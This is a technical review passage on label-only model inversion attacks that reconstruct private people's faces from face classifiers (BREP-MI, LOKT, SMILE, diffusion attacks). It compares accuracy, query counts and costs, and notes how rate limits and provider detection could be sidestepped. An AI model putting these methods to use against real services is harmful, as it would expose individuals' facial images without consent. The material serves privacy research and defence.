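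Kahla and colleagues argue that the problem matters little in practice, because few identities reach the largest radii and the final accuracy of 75.67% is close to the best available. Their figures support this. The full search produced correct images for 227 of 300 people. If the attacker had stopped each search at radius 9.65, and kept the result from 7.43 for the nine people whose searches got no farther, the other 291 people would have contributed 226 correct images and the nine between zero and nine. The total would have been between 226 and 235, or 75.3% to 78.3%. Searching past 9.65 therefore gained at most one correct image on balance and may have lost as many as eight.

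Stopping earlier would also have saved many queries. Every search ends with 1,000 failed rounds, each using 32 queries for the sphere and one for the attempted move. The stopping rule therefore adds about 33,000 queries per person, in rounds that cannot change the output.

However, only someone with the evaluation results could know that 9.65 was a good radius to stop at. The scale of the latent space depends on the generator, and the size of the decision regions depends on the target model and its classes, so the same radius may not work with another generator or target. An attacker could estimate a good radius by running the search against a classifier trained on some of the public identities, whose photographs are available for checking the results. How well the estimate carries over depends on how closely that classifier resembles the target.

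### Different starting points

Kahla and colleagues' three CelebA runs ended at 75.67%, 76.33% and 75.67%, or 227, 229 and 227 people. Each run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting points and the directions drawn on every sphere.

If each person had an independent 76% chance of being reconstructed correctly in each run, the total would typically vary by about seven people. These totals vary less, as one would expect if some people are reliably easy to reconstruct and others reliably hard. But there were only three runs, and Kahla and colleagues report only the totals, not whether the same people were correct each time. They also show example images from the different runs, in which poor and dissimilar starting faces end up close to the real person.

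Other researchers have obtained similar results. Nguyen and colleagues report 73.93%, with a spread of 4.98 points, for BREP-MI against the same type of CelebA classifier. *Robust Privacy* reports 73% using the recommended settings on 100 CelebA identities. With only 100 people, chance could shift the result by up to about nine points either way, so 73% is consistent with the original result. All these experiments used the same collection and target architecture, so they show that the search is repeatable in that setting, but not that it works equally well in others.

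The attacker could also partly check the results by repeating the search from several starting points and using a public face-recognition model to see whether the resulting images show the same person. If they do not, at least some must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because every run uses the same generator and target model and could make the same mistake.

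## Success rates and query costs of boundary repulsion

The 2022 experiments in which BREP-MI reached a 75.67% success rate on CelebA also covered two smaller face datasets and two other network architectures. Kahla and colleagues cropped every photograph to its centre and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the target models to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, 50 from Pubfig83 and 200 from FaceScrub, and trained the generators on photographs of the other people in each dataset.

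"Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion" tests BREP-MI on the same people as three other attacks: the white-box attacks GMI and KED-MI, and LB-MI (learning-based model inversion), which uses confidence scores.

| Private data | Target model | People attacked | GMI | KED-MI | LB-MI | BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | FaceNet64 | 300 | 32.00% | 82.00% | 1.67% | 75.67% |
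| CelebA | IR152 | 300 | 26.00% | 83.00% | 0.33% | 72.00% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 300 | 15.00% | 69.00% | 1.33% | 63.33% |
| Pubfig83 | FaceNet64 | 50 | 24.00% | 62.00% | 2.00% | 66.00% |
| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | 200 | 19.00% | 48.00% | 0.50% | 35.68% |

BREP-MI beat GMI in all five tests. It trailed KED-MI by 6 to 12 percentage points in four of them and beat it on Pubfig83, though only by 33 people to 31. The FaceScrub score of 35.68% cannot be a share of 200 people, because it would not give a whole number. It matches 71 out of 199, so the count probably leaves one person out.

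All the attacks that worked at all did worst on VGG16. Kahla and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy, arguing that an attacker can recover more from a classifier that recognises people better.

FaceScrub was the hardest dataset for every attack, and the boundary repulsion paper does not explain why. A shortage of private photographs is not the reason, because the FaceScrub classifier trained on about 205 photographs per person, compared with 30 for CelebA, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who used the same splits. Narrow public data cannot be the main reason either, because a generator trained on the much broader FFHQ raised the score only to 39.20%.

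### Why the attack with confidence scores did worst

LB-MI reconstructed 5 of 300 people on the first CelebA classifier, 1 of 50 on Pubfig83 and 1 of 200 on FaceScrub. The last two results match what random guessing would give. Despite these results, the best attack with scores must do at least as well as the best attack without them, because an attacker who receives scores can ignore everything except the top class and run BREP-MI. Kahla and colleagues also say that a score-based attack should in theory set an upper bound on the performance of theirs.

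In LB-MI, the attacker submits public photographs to the target model, records the list of scores for each and trains a network to turn every list back into its photograph. To reconstruct a person, the attacker gives this network an invented list, with 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. One problem is that few of the lists it trained on look like that, because strangers' faces rarely get such confident scores. Li and colleagues observed this difference in another face classifier, which gave lower top scores to faces from public sources than to the private photographs. LB-MI also doesn't improve candidate faces by testing them on the target model, and it has no GAN to keep its output realistic.

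Li and colleagues' own attack, SMILE, makes better use of scores. The attacker submits 2,500 generated faces, trains a copy of the target model on the answers, inverts the copy, and then refines each reconstruction with about 1,000 more scored queries. In an appendix, they test a version that receives only labels and skips the refinement. Across eight combinations of target model, generator and copy, SMILE's attack accuracy was 39% to 90% with scores and 16% to 39% with labels. The extra refinement queries explain some of the gap, but the label-only version had easier targets, since it attacked the people to whom the classifier assigned the most generated faces.

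### Reconciling 10,000 queries with 60,000

Kahla and colleagues write that recovering a representative image takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. They do not show the calculation, but their round counts reproduce it. Each round tests 32 points, and the CelebA searches needed an average of 336 rounds to reach a radius of 7.43 and 503 to reach 9.65:

$$336 \times 32 \approx 10{,}800, \qquad 503 \times 32 \approx 16{,}100.$$

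Attack accuracy was already close to its final level at those radii, but the range excludes the 1,000 failed rounds at the end of every search.

Nguyen and colleagues counted the queries for the whole attack, including those that find the first matches. Attacking the FaceNet64 classifier took 17.98 million queries for 300 people, or about 59,900 per person.

The 2022 round counts give nearly the same figure. If each of the 300 searches took the average number of rounds for the largest radius it reached, the searches needed about 710 rounds each to reach that radius, at up to 33 queries per round.

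| Part of the search | Rounds | Queries per person |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the last sphere that passed | 710 | 23,000 |
| Final failed rounds | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Total | 1,710 | 56,000 |

This estimate is about 6% below Nguyen and colleagues' count. The final failed rounds therefore account for more than half of the attack's queries.

Unless Nguyen and colleagues changed the stopping rule, the 17.98 million queries must cover only one search per person. Their accuracy figure was probably averaged over five reconstructions per person, because 73.93% is impossible with 300 images but equals 1,109 out of 1,500. If the query count also covered all five, each reconstruction would have used about 12,000 queries, in line with the 2022 range, but the final failed rounds of 1,500 searches would alone use 49.5 million.

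The attack used almost the same number of queries on the other two architectures, 18.06 million on IR152 and 18.12 million on VGG16, even though it was 16 percentage points less accurate on VGG16 than on FaceNet64. An attacker therefore cannot tell from the number of queries whether the attack is working.

In the 2022 CelebA run, accuracy was 23% after an average of about 1,200 queries per person, 56% after 5,000 and 71.67% after 10,800, so the gain per thousand queries shrank as the budget grew. Kahla and colleagues, however, describe accuracy as growing exponentially with the query budget until it starts to fall.

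### More points per sphere or more rounds

Kahla and colleagues found that, on all three collections, using more rounds worked slightly better with a small query budget, while using more points per sphere, $N$, worked better with a large one.

The update rule explains the advantage of more rounds. Near a flat boundary, the part of the unscaled average direction that points the right way has an expected length of

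$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

or about 0.04 in a latent space of $d=100$ dimensions, and $N$ does not appear in this formula. A round with 8 points thus moves the latent vector as far in the right direction, on average, as a round with 128 points and the same step size. It also moves it farther sideways, but because those errors partly cancel, small samples cover more ground per query without drifting more in proportion.

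The next table applies the earlier formulas to a budget of 16,000 queries in 100 dimensions. The fourth column gives the largest share of a sphere that could lie outside the target class, at 95% confidence, after the sphere passes one test.

| Points per sphere | Rounds within the budget | Cosine of one estimate | Share that could lie outside | Queries for 1,000 failed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
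| 8 | 1,778 | 0.16 | 31% | 9,000 |
| 32 | 485 | 0.31 | 9% | 33,000 |
| 128 | 124 | 0.54 | 2% | 129,000 |

With 8 points, many spheres would pass by chance, and the attacker would record poor points and enlarge the sphere too soon. These errors matter more as the search goes on, which suggests that larger values of $N$ do better with large query budgets mainly because the test is stricter. But the calculation assumes a flat boundary. In a narrow region with boundaries on several sides, a more accurate direction could also justify the extra queries.

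With a larger $N$, the stopping rule also requires more queries. An attacker who uses 128 points and keeps the limit of 1,000 failed rounds makes about twice as many queries in those rounds as the standard attack makes in total.

### Prices, rate limits and detection

At \$0.001 per query, the low end of commercial prices, the 60,000 queries for one person cost \$60, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who wants one particular face. The full attack on 300 people costs about \$18,000. Stopping at 16,000 queries would reduce the price to \$16 per person, but the attacker would have to know when to stop.

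Rate limits slow the attack without preventing it. Kahla and colleagues give Google's Cloud Vision as an example of a service that limits queries per minute. If a service allowed 60 queries a minute, reconstructing one person would take about 17 hours, and reconstructing 300 people would take about seven months. Running the rounds in sequence adds little delay, because there are only about 1,700 of them and the attacker can submit all 32 points of a round together. An attacker with several accounts could also search for several people at the same time.

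Detection may be the bigger risk for the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that attacking one person produces a long series of faces with similar features, which a provider could easily notice and block. In BREP-MI's final rounds, the attacker draws over 30,000 faces around a latent vector that barely moves. None of the BREP-MI experiments described here ran against a live commercial service, so how quickly a provider would react is unknown.

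The number of targets determines which attack needs the fewest queries. The next table combines the query counts for BREP-MI and LOKT with Li and colleagues' figures for three attacks that use scores: the reinforcement-learning attack of Han and colleagues, SMILE, and MIRROR, which uses a genetic search.

| Attack | Receives | Queries shared by all targets | Further queries per person | Total for 50 people |
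|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | Labels | Few | 60,000 | 3 million |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.66 million | 0 | 12.66 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores | 0 | 80,000 | 4 million |
| MIRROR | Scores | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.1 million |
| SMILE | Scores | 2,500 | 1,000 | 52,500 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that LOKT needs 30% fewer queries than BREP-MI, which is true for reconstructing 300 people. But LOKT uses its queries to train copies of the whole classifier, so it needs all of them even to reconstruct one person. At 60,000 queries per person, BREP-MI needs fewer queries in total for up to about 210 people. The table also shows that receiving scores does not guarantee a low query count, since the reinforcement-learning attack receives scores and uses more queries per person than BREP-MI.

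### Replications since 2022

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the attack on the target models that the BREP-MI team had released. They also ran KED-MI and PLG-MI, a newer white-box attack.

| Private data | Target model | BREP-MI, 2022 | BREP-MI, 2023 | KED-MI, 2023 | PLG-MI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | FaceNet64 | 75.67% | 73.93% | 81.13% | 99.00% |
| CelebA | IR152 | 72.00% | 71.47% | 79.87% | 100.00% |
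| CelebA | VGG16 | 63.33% | 57.40% | 74.07% | 97.00% |
| Pubfig83 | FaceNet64 | 66.00% | 55.60% | 66.00% | 99.60% |
| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | 35.68% | 40.20% | 55.20% | 92.50% |

The original results hold up well on CelebA, where *Robust Privacy* also obtained 73% in 2026, but they are less stable on the smaller collections. BREP-MI's original lead over KED-MI on Pubfig83 was only two people, so it is unsurprising that it later became a deficit of ten points.

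The comparison with white-box attacks has changed more. In 2022, BREP-MI's scores were close to those of the best attacks with full access to the classifier. Kahla and colleagues took this as a sign that white-box attacks could still improve. PLG-MI, a later white-box attack, scores about 25 percentage points higher than BREP-MI on the same FaceNet64 classifier.

### Larger images and newer label-only attacks

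A face is recognisable but coarse at 64 by 64 pixels. BREP-MI reached 50.33% accuracy against a ResNet-152 classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on CelebA photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. The fairest comparison is with the 71.47% they had measured against IR152, which takes smaller images and is adapted from the same network design.

BREP-MI searches the latent space, so the number of pixels does not affect the search directly. The attack can still do worse at a higher resolution if the generator makes less convincing faces, the target model differs, or the latent vector is longer. LOKT lost about as many points as BREP-MI in the same comparison, so the drop is probably due more to the generator or the target model than to boundary repulsion.

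BREP-MI would need more queries with StyleGAN generators, which produce detailed portraits from 512 latent numbers. It would need about 165 points per sphere to match the accuracy that 32 points give in 100 dimensions, or roughly five times as many queries per round. Li and colleagues, who attacked classifiers of larger images, did not test BREP-MI because they expected attacks designed for small images to produce distorted faces.

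The label-only version of SMILE handles larger images with far fewer queries. It attacked two classifiers of 8,631 people, one taking images of 160 by 160 pixels and the other 224 by 224. With 20,000 queries in total for 49 people, or about 400 each, attack accuracy was between 24% and 55%. 2,500 draws were enough to identify about half of the 2,000 people to whom the classifier assigned the most faces after 40,000 draws, so an attacker can find many of the easiest targets with relatively few draws.

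This saving depends on choosing targets based on the classifier's outputs. An attacker who wants a particular person's face would benefit only if that person were among the most exposed.

Boundary repulsion remains a standard test for named targets. Liu and Zhu used it in October 2026 to measure how much information compressed biometric classifiers reveal. The label-only attacks in their review all first appeared in 2022 or 2023.

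## Attacks that learn from the labels instead of searching

In boundary repulsion, the attacker uses each label to decide where to move next, and almost nothing the attacker learns about one person helps reconstruct another. Other label-only attacks keep the labels and train a network on them.

| Attack | What goes in | What the attacker trains | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOKT (2023) | Public photographs of other people | A generator and one or more copies of the target model | The result of a white-box attack on the copies |
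| Ye and colleagues (2022) | Photographs of the target people | A network that turns confidence scores into images | The image for an estimated list of scores |
| *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) | Public photographs of other people | A diffusion model that takes a label as input | Images generated for the target's label |

### How LOKT copies the target model

A *surrogate model* is a copy of the target model that the attacker trains on the target's predicted labels. The attacker owns the surrogate, so they can read its confidence scores, compute its gradients and run any white-box attack on it.

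The obvious way to make a surrogate is to submit public photographs to the target classifier and train a new classifier on the labels it returns. Nguyen and colleagues found that this produced a poor surrogate. The target classifier assigned some people's labels to very few photographs, so the surrogate learned little about those people. The public CelebA set also had only 30,000 photographs, an average of 30 for each of the 1,000 classes.

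LOKT generates its own training images instead. It adapts ACGAN, a type of GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as random numbers, and whose discriminator has a classifier head that predicts the class. An ordinary ACGAN learns from correctly labelled real photographs, which this attacker does not have. The LOKT version, T-ACGAN, gets its labels from the target model:

1. Choose a class $y$ and random numbers $z$, and generate the image $x_f = G(z,y)$.
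2. Submit $x_f$ to the target model $T$ and record the hard label $\tilde{y}=T(x_f)$.
3. Train the discriminator to tell $x_f$ from a public photograph $x_p$, and train the classifier head to predict $\tilde{y}$.
4. Train the generator to make images that the discriminator accepts as real and the classifier head assigns to $y$.

The discriminator $D$ and classifier head $C$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real}\mid x_p)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c=\tilde{y}\mid x_f)],$$

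and the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c=y\mid x_f)].$$

An ordinary ACGAN uses the requested label $y$ in both the classifier head's loss and the generator's loss. LOKT's version, T-ACGAN, replaces $y$ with the target model's label $\tilde{y}$ in the classifier head's loss. Suppose the attacker requests person 12 early in training, when the generator's output does not yet depend on the requested label, and the target model labels the resulting face as person 847. An ordinary ACGAN would train the classifier head to label this face as person 12, while T-ACGAN trains it to match the target model's label, 847. The generator's loss still uses the requested label, so its next update moves the output towards person 12. The gradient for that update has to come through the classifier head, because the target model's hard label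 provides none.

Requested and returned labels almost never matched during the first 5,000 training steps, but they matched more and more often after that. As matches become more common, the attacker can correct the imbalance between classes by requesting the same number of images for each person.

The attacker can then use the classifier head as the surrogate. They can instead generate 500 images per class, label them with the target model and train a separate classifier on them. Nguyen and colleagues trained DenseNet-161, a standard image classifier, and an ensemble of three DenseNets this way.

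In the last stage, the attacker runs the white-box attack PLG-MI on the surrogate, using the T-ACGAN generator. Peng and colleagues describe PLG-MI as using a max-margin loss, so the LOKT attacker maximises the margin directly, but on the surrogate instead of the target model.

### Why a copy trained on labels learns which images score highly

LOKT works only if images that score highly on the surrogate also score highly on the target model. They may not, because the surrogate's training data gives the same label to an image that barely received it and to one deep inside the decision region.

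Nguyen and colleagues explain the agreement by the order in which networks learn. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that deep networks fit simple, general patterns before they fit exceptions. The easy cases are the generated faces that most resemble others of the same identity, and the target model tends to score them highly. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a surrogate on the labels, its probabilities also rose faster for the easy faces. By the 200th pass through the data, the surrogate gave high probabilities to many easy faces but few hard ones.

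A simple calculation shows how labels can turn into scores. Suppose the surrogate cannot yet tell the faces in some group apart, so it gives them all the same probability $p$ of being the target. If the target model gives a share $q$ of them the target label, the average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. A group in which 98% of the faces receive the label gets a score of 0.98, and a group split evenly by the decision boundary gets 0.5. The surrogate's score then measures how consistently similar faces receive the label, much as BREP-MI's spheres do. This works only while the surrogate generalises across similar faces. If it memorised every label, all its training images would score highly and the ranking among them would disappear.

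Nguyen and colleagues compared the surrogate with the target model on generated faces that the surrogate assigned to a class with a probability above 0.9. Most of these faces also had high probabilities under the target model, and few had low ones. This held for the 500,000 faces used to train the surrogate and for another 500,000 not used in training.

The test covers unmodified faces from the generator, but a white-box attack then optimises them against the surrogate and could exploit the surrogate's errors. Attack accuracy is a better test of whether that happens. An attacker can also check each finished reconstruction with one query to the target model and discard it if the label is wrong.

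### How well LOKT works

Nguyen and colleagues first compared ways of training a surrogate, with the same network design and white-box attack, KED-MI, each time. Attack accuracy was 42.07% with T-ACGAN and 5.87% with a surrogate trained on labelled public photographs, which rose to 9.60% when they used altered copies of the photographs to balance the classes. Ordinary ACGANs trained on the same two sets reached 6.47% and 7.87%, respectively.

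The methods compared used different numbers of queries. The simpler surrogates learned from 30,000 photographs and their altered copies, while T-ACGAN used 12.16 million labels. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the training method rather than the additional labels.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of white-box attack. The next table gives attack accuracy for the FaceNet64 classifier trained on CelebA, with the target model itself in the last row for reference.

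| Model that the attacker inverts | KED-MI | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|
| T-ACGAN's classifier head | 42.07% | 81.00% |
| DenseNet-161 surrogate | 65.07% | 92.80% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | 69.00% | 93.93% |
| Target model | 81.13% | 99.00% |

LOKT's main result is 93.93%, compared with 73.93% for BREP-MI against the same classifier. With KED-MI instead of PLG-MI, even the ensemble did worse than BREP-MI, so LOKT's lead comes from combining the surrogate with PLG-MI and a class-conditional generator, rather than from the surrogate alone.

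Other explanations for the lead are less convincing. The generator's architecture is unlikely to explain it, because LOKT still reached 93.20% with a generator based on BREP-MI's architecture. A lucky training run is also unlikely, because three complete runs averaged 93.11%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the DenseNet family by training twelve architectures on the private photographs and attacking the resulting models, which a real attacker could not do, and this may have helped LOKT. But the classifier head did not depend on that choice, and it also beat BREP-MI when used with PLG-MI.

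LOKT had a similar lead on the other collections. All these results are for FaceNet64 target models, and the LOKT column uses the ensemble.

| Private data | Public data | BREP-MI | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.93% | 93.93% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.00% | 62.07% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.20% | 58.60% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.30% | 53.70% |
| Pubfig83 | Pubfig83 | 55.60% | 80.00% |
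| Pubfig83 | FFHQ | 72.80% | 94.40% |

Replacing CelebA with FFHQ as the public data lowered LOKT's attack accuracy by 32 percentage points and BREP-MI's by 31, so LOKT is just as sensitive to the source of the public photographs. On images of 128 by 128 pixels, LOKT reached 70.60% and BREP-MI 50.33%. LOKT's accuracy was also more than 20 points higher against two classifiers trained to resist inversion.

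People preferred LOKT's images too, though less decisively. Paid workers saw five photographs of a person and chose which of two reconstructions looked more like that person. In 1,000 comparisons involving 50 identities, they chose LOKT's 64.3% of the time and BREP-MI's 35.7%. Since the workers had to choose one, the result doesn't show how often either image was a good likeness.

On CelebA, LOKT even beat KED-MI, which had full access to the target model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* warns that researchers have made such comparisons only with early white-box attacks on small images, and expects recent high-resolution white-box attacks to do better than label-only ones.

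LOKT used 12.66 million queries for the CelebA classifier, including 500,000 to label training images for the separate surrogates. The other 12.16 million equal 95,000 batches of 128 images, which is consistent with the roughly 100,000 discriminator updates in Nguyen and colleagues' settings. Smaller classifiers should need fewer queries. Nguyen and colleagues trained T-ACGAN for 20,000 iterations on CelebA, 5,000 on FaceScrub and 3,000 on Pubfig83. If queries scale with iterations, the attack would take about 3.1 million queries for FaceScrub and 1.8 million for Pubfig83.

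### Estimating confidence scores from label changes

Ye and colleagues use labels to estimate the scores that the target model does not return. They then train an inversion network, as in LB-MI, to turn lists of scores into images. Their attacker already has a few photographs of the people the classifier identifies, about 20 per person for FaceScrub and 5 for CelebA. They deliberately chose poor photographs, such as side views.

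For each person, the attacker estimates a list of scores in five steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the person's photographs, submit them and record the share $\mu$ that lose the label.
2. Convert this share into a distance from the decision boundary, $d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
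3. Train a simple linear classifier, with weights $w$, to separate the person's photographs from other people's.
4. Treat the target model as if it were this linear classifier, which gives a score of $h = 1/(1+e^{-d\lVert w\rVert})$.
5. Divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

If 16% of the noisy photographs no longer get the label, the estimated distance is about $\sigma$. With $\sigma\lVert w\rVert=1.5$, the label's score is 0.82, and in a ten-class classifier each of the other nine labels gets 0.02.

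The conversion in step 2 is exact only when the boundary is flat. For other shapes, the theorem behind it gives an upper limit on the distance, so the attacker may overestimate the score. The estimate is also coarse, because with one noisy copy of each of 20 photographs, $\mu$ can only be a multiple of 5%. If no copy loses the label, the estimated score is 1.

The attacker repeats these steps on random subsets of each person's photographs, pairs each estimated list with a random photograph from its subset, and trains the inversion network to minimise the squared difference between its output and that photograph. This error is smallest when the network outputs the average of the photographs paired with similar lists. The network therefore tends to blend the attacker's own photographs of the person, and the target model mainly influences the score attached to each subset.

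Estimating the score helped, with a squared error on FaceScrub of 0.221, compared with 0.297 when the attacker set the target's score to 1. The reconstructions of digits and FaceScrub faces were recognisable, but those of CelebA faces and small colour photographs of objects were not. On CelebA, even an attacker with the full list of scores got average-looking faces whose sex and identity were impossible to make out.

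Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to a target model poorly trained on only about 20 photographs per person. They may be partly right, since their classifier covered 9,881 people. But BREP-MI and LOKT both succeed against CelebA classifiers trained on about 30 photographs per person, so the inversion network may also be part of the cause.

### Training a diffusion model on the target's labels

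The attack in *Unstoppable Attack* needs no photographs of the target people. The attacker submits each public photograph to the target model once and uses the returned label to train a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, the attacker mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

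where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,500 steps. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the target model's label for the photograph, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,T(x_0))\rVert^2.$$

To generate a face, the attacker starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the predicted noise while supplying the label of the person they want.

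The attacker also leaves out the label in 10% of training examples, so that the network learns to predict noise without one. During generation they combine the two predictions for the target label $l$,

$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,l)-\omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. In a perfectly trained network, each prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log density of noisy images. By Bayes' rule, the combined prediction then moves the image in the direction

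$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid l)+\omega\,\nabla\log p(l\mid x_t).$$

The first term makes the image look like a public photograph that received the label. The second raises the probability that the target model would give that label to the clean photograph behind the noise. The diffusion model therefore contains an implicit surrogate of the target model, even though the attacker never trains a separate classifier.

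The attacker then adjusts the brightness of the generated images. To choose among them, they randomly crop and flip each image several times, submit the altered versions to the classifier, and keep the images whose versions most often receive the target label.

The main test used CelebA photographs to attack a classifier of 530 people from FaceScrub. Removing the 296 people who were in both collections left 195,721 photographs, or about 369 per target on average. Attack accuracy was 56.13%, and the target was among the evaluation classifier's top five classes for 84.54% of images.

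Raising the guidance strength $\omega$ from 1 to 8 increased accuracy from 33.89% to 57.92%, but made the images less similar to the private photographs on a perceptual measure. The main experiment used $\omega=4$ as a compromise. The brightness adjustment, which darkens the midtones by raising pixel values to the power 2.3, added 18 points to the 38.32% accuracy obtained without it. It did not change any face's shape, so some of the measured success depends on how the evaluation classifier responds to brightness.

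Accuracy also depended on the target model and on how many public photographs it assigned to each person. It reached 68.18% for people assigned more than 750 photographs, and it averaged 74.8% against IR152, a more accurate classifier.

Accuracy was slightly lower, at 54.15%, when the 296 shared people were left in the public set. Each of these people had about 23 photographs. Even if the target model recognised all of them, they would be few compared with the hundreds of other photographs that received the same label.

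*Unstoppable Attack* reports almost the same accuracy, 56.19%, for the white-box attack PLG-MI, but the version tested only generated and filtered images, without the usual optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues' full version reached 92.50% against a different FaceScrub classifier. The diffusion attack is therefore about as accurate as PLG-MI without optimisation, but less accurate than the full attack. *Unstoppable Attack* does not directly compare the diffusion attack with BREP-MI or LOKT.

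An attacker who had confidence scores could choose better training photographs. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024), the attacker ranks all public photographs by the classifier's score for each person and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Every person then gets the same number of training images, even if the classifier assigns no photographs to them.

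### Searching and learning compared

BREP-MI needs about 60,000 queries for each person attacked, whereas LOKT and the diffusion attack make most of their queries only once, however many people are attacked. The diffusion attack uses far fewer queries than LOKT. Labelling its public photographs took about 196,000, fewer than BREP-MI would need for four people. Filtering adds more queries for each target. Testing 48 candidates with 100 alterations each, for example, would take 4,800 queries per person.

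The diffusion attack instead requires a lot of computation. One pass through the CelebA photographs took 33 minutes on two graphics processors, so the maximum of 300 passes would take about a week, or roughly 330 processor-hours. That is slightly more than the 306 that Nguyen and colleagues report for their main comparison of LOKT with BREP-MI, which they ran three times.

In the diffusion attack, the attacker can choose and submit all the photographs before training begins, at whatever pace the service allows. But in BREP-MI and LOKT, later images depend on earlier labels, so a slow service delays the whole attack.

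All of these attacks need images that already receive the target label, but the number they need varies. BREP-MI needs one. LOKT's generator can turn a few matches into many, but if a class never appears among the labels, the classifier head learns only to lower that class's score. A person whose label is given to one in a million images would be expected to appear about 12 times in 12 million generated images, even if the generator did not improve. At the same rate, the person would have less than a one-in-five chance of appearing among the diffusion attack's 196,000 public photographs, and that attack cannot make more images during training. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by making a much stronger assumption, that the attacker starts with pictures of the person.

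Of the four attacks, only BREP-MI explicitly moves towards the class centre, but the idea of a neighbourhood that consistently receives the label reappears in the others. LOKT maximises the surrogate's margin, which can reflect how consistently similar faces receive the label. In the diffusion attack, one noisy image could have come from many clean photographs, and guidance favours noisy images for which most of those photographs would receive the label. The attack's final filter is even closer to BREP-MI's sphere test, but uses crops and flips instead of random latent directions. Ye and colleagues measure distance from the boundary but do not try to increase it, and training pushes their network towards an average of the attacker's photographs.

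LOKT has the strongest published results for reconstructing many people from one classifier. BREP-MI is simpler and needs fewer queries to reconstruct one or a few specific people. The diffusion attack could be the best option under a tight query limit, but confirming this would require testing the attacks on the same target models.

### Successors since 2025

The label-only version of SMILE, the 2025 attack by Li and colleagues, trains surrogates with far fewer queries than LOKT. The attacker starts with a face-recognition network trained on other people and retrains only its last two layers, because retraining every layer on so little data destroys the facial features it has already learned. In one test with scores for 2,500 images, a fully retrained surrogate recognised 0.42% of the private photographs, compared with 2.58% when only the final layer was retrained.

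SMILE also trains three sets of final layers to make different predictions, and it gives more weight to rare classes. The main version estimates rarity from the ten highest-scoring classes for each image, which a label-only attacker cannot see.

SMILE's attack accuracy rose slowly, on average, with more labels. Across eight combinations of target model, generator and surrogate, it averaged 25% with 2,500 queries, 28% with 5,000, 33% with 10,000 and 36% with 20,000. For one combination, accuracy fell from 59% to 45%, a difference of seven people out of 49, when the budget doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 queries. These averages are for the most exposed people, not for named targets.

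*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, also from 2025, combines learning with a procedure that resembles BREP-MI's growing sphere. The attacker starts with an image from a text-to-image model, chosen because the classifier gives it the right label, and submits several noisy versions of it. If all of them keep the label, the attacker saves them as training data and repeats the step with more noise. The attacker stops for that class as soon as a label changes.

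The saved images are meant to be less distinctive than the originals, because a copy trained only on clear examples imitates the target model poorly. BREP-MI uses almost the same test to find a typical image, whereas this attack uses the noisy images only to copy the classifier.

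## Whether the reconstructions show the private person

Apart from a few human studies, the success rates so far come from evaluation classifiers, so BREP-MI's 75.67% on CelebA does not mean that someone who knows the people attacked would recognise three quarters of them.

### How two classifiers can agree on the wrong face

The target model and the evaluation classifier are trained on the same photographs, and both assign every face, even a stranger's, to one of the same 1,000 people. If only one of those people has both heavy eyebrows and a narrow chin, both networks can learn to identify that person by this combination, and both may then assign that person's label to a stranger who has it. An attacker who searches for the label could end up with the stranger's face, and the evaluation would count it as a success.

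Two networks trained on the same photographs can also learn the same faint patterns, which may be invisible to people. An attack that reproduces those patterns can make both networks predict the intended label without making the image look more like the person.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, connect such failures to adversarial examples. The kind that HopSkipJump makes, in which a tiny change alters the label, is called Type II. In a Type I example, the image changes so much that it shows someone else, but the label stays the same. Let $T$ be the target model, $h$ an ideal human observer, $x$ a real photograph of the target and $x'$ a failed reconstruction. Then

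$$T(x')=T(x) \quad\text{and}\quad h(x')\neq h(x),$$

which is also the definition of a Type I example. The match in definitions proves little by itself, because any photograph of a stranger that happens to get the target label meets the same two conditions.

Their transfer test is more informative. They attacked a FaceScrub classifier with PPA and collected the reconstructions that did not show the target person. A separate evaluation classifier still classified 89.04% of these as the target. For comparison, they assigned random FaceScrub names to photographs of strangers from FFHQ, and the evaluation classifier predicted the assigned name for 0.94% of the photographs. With a different evaluation classifier, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

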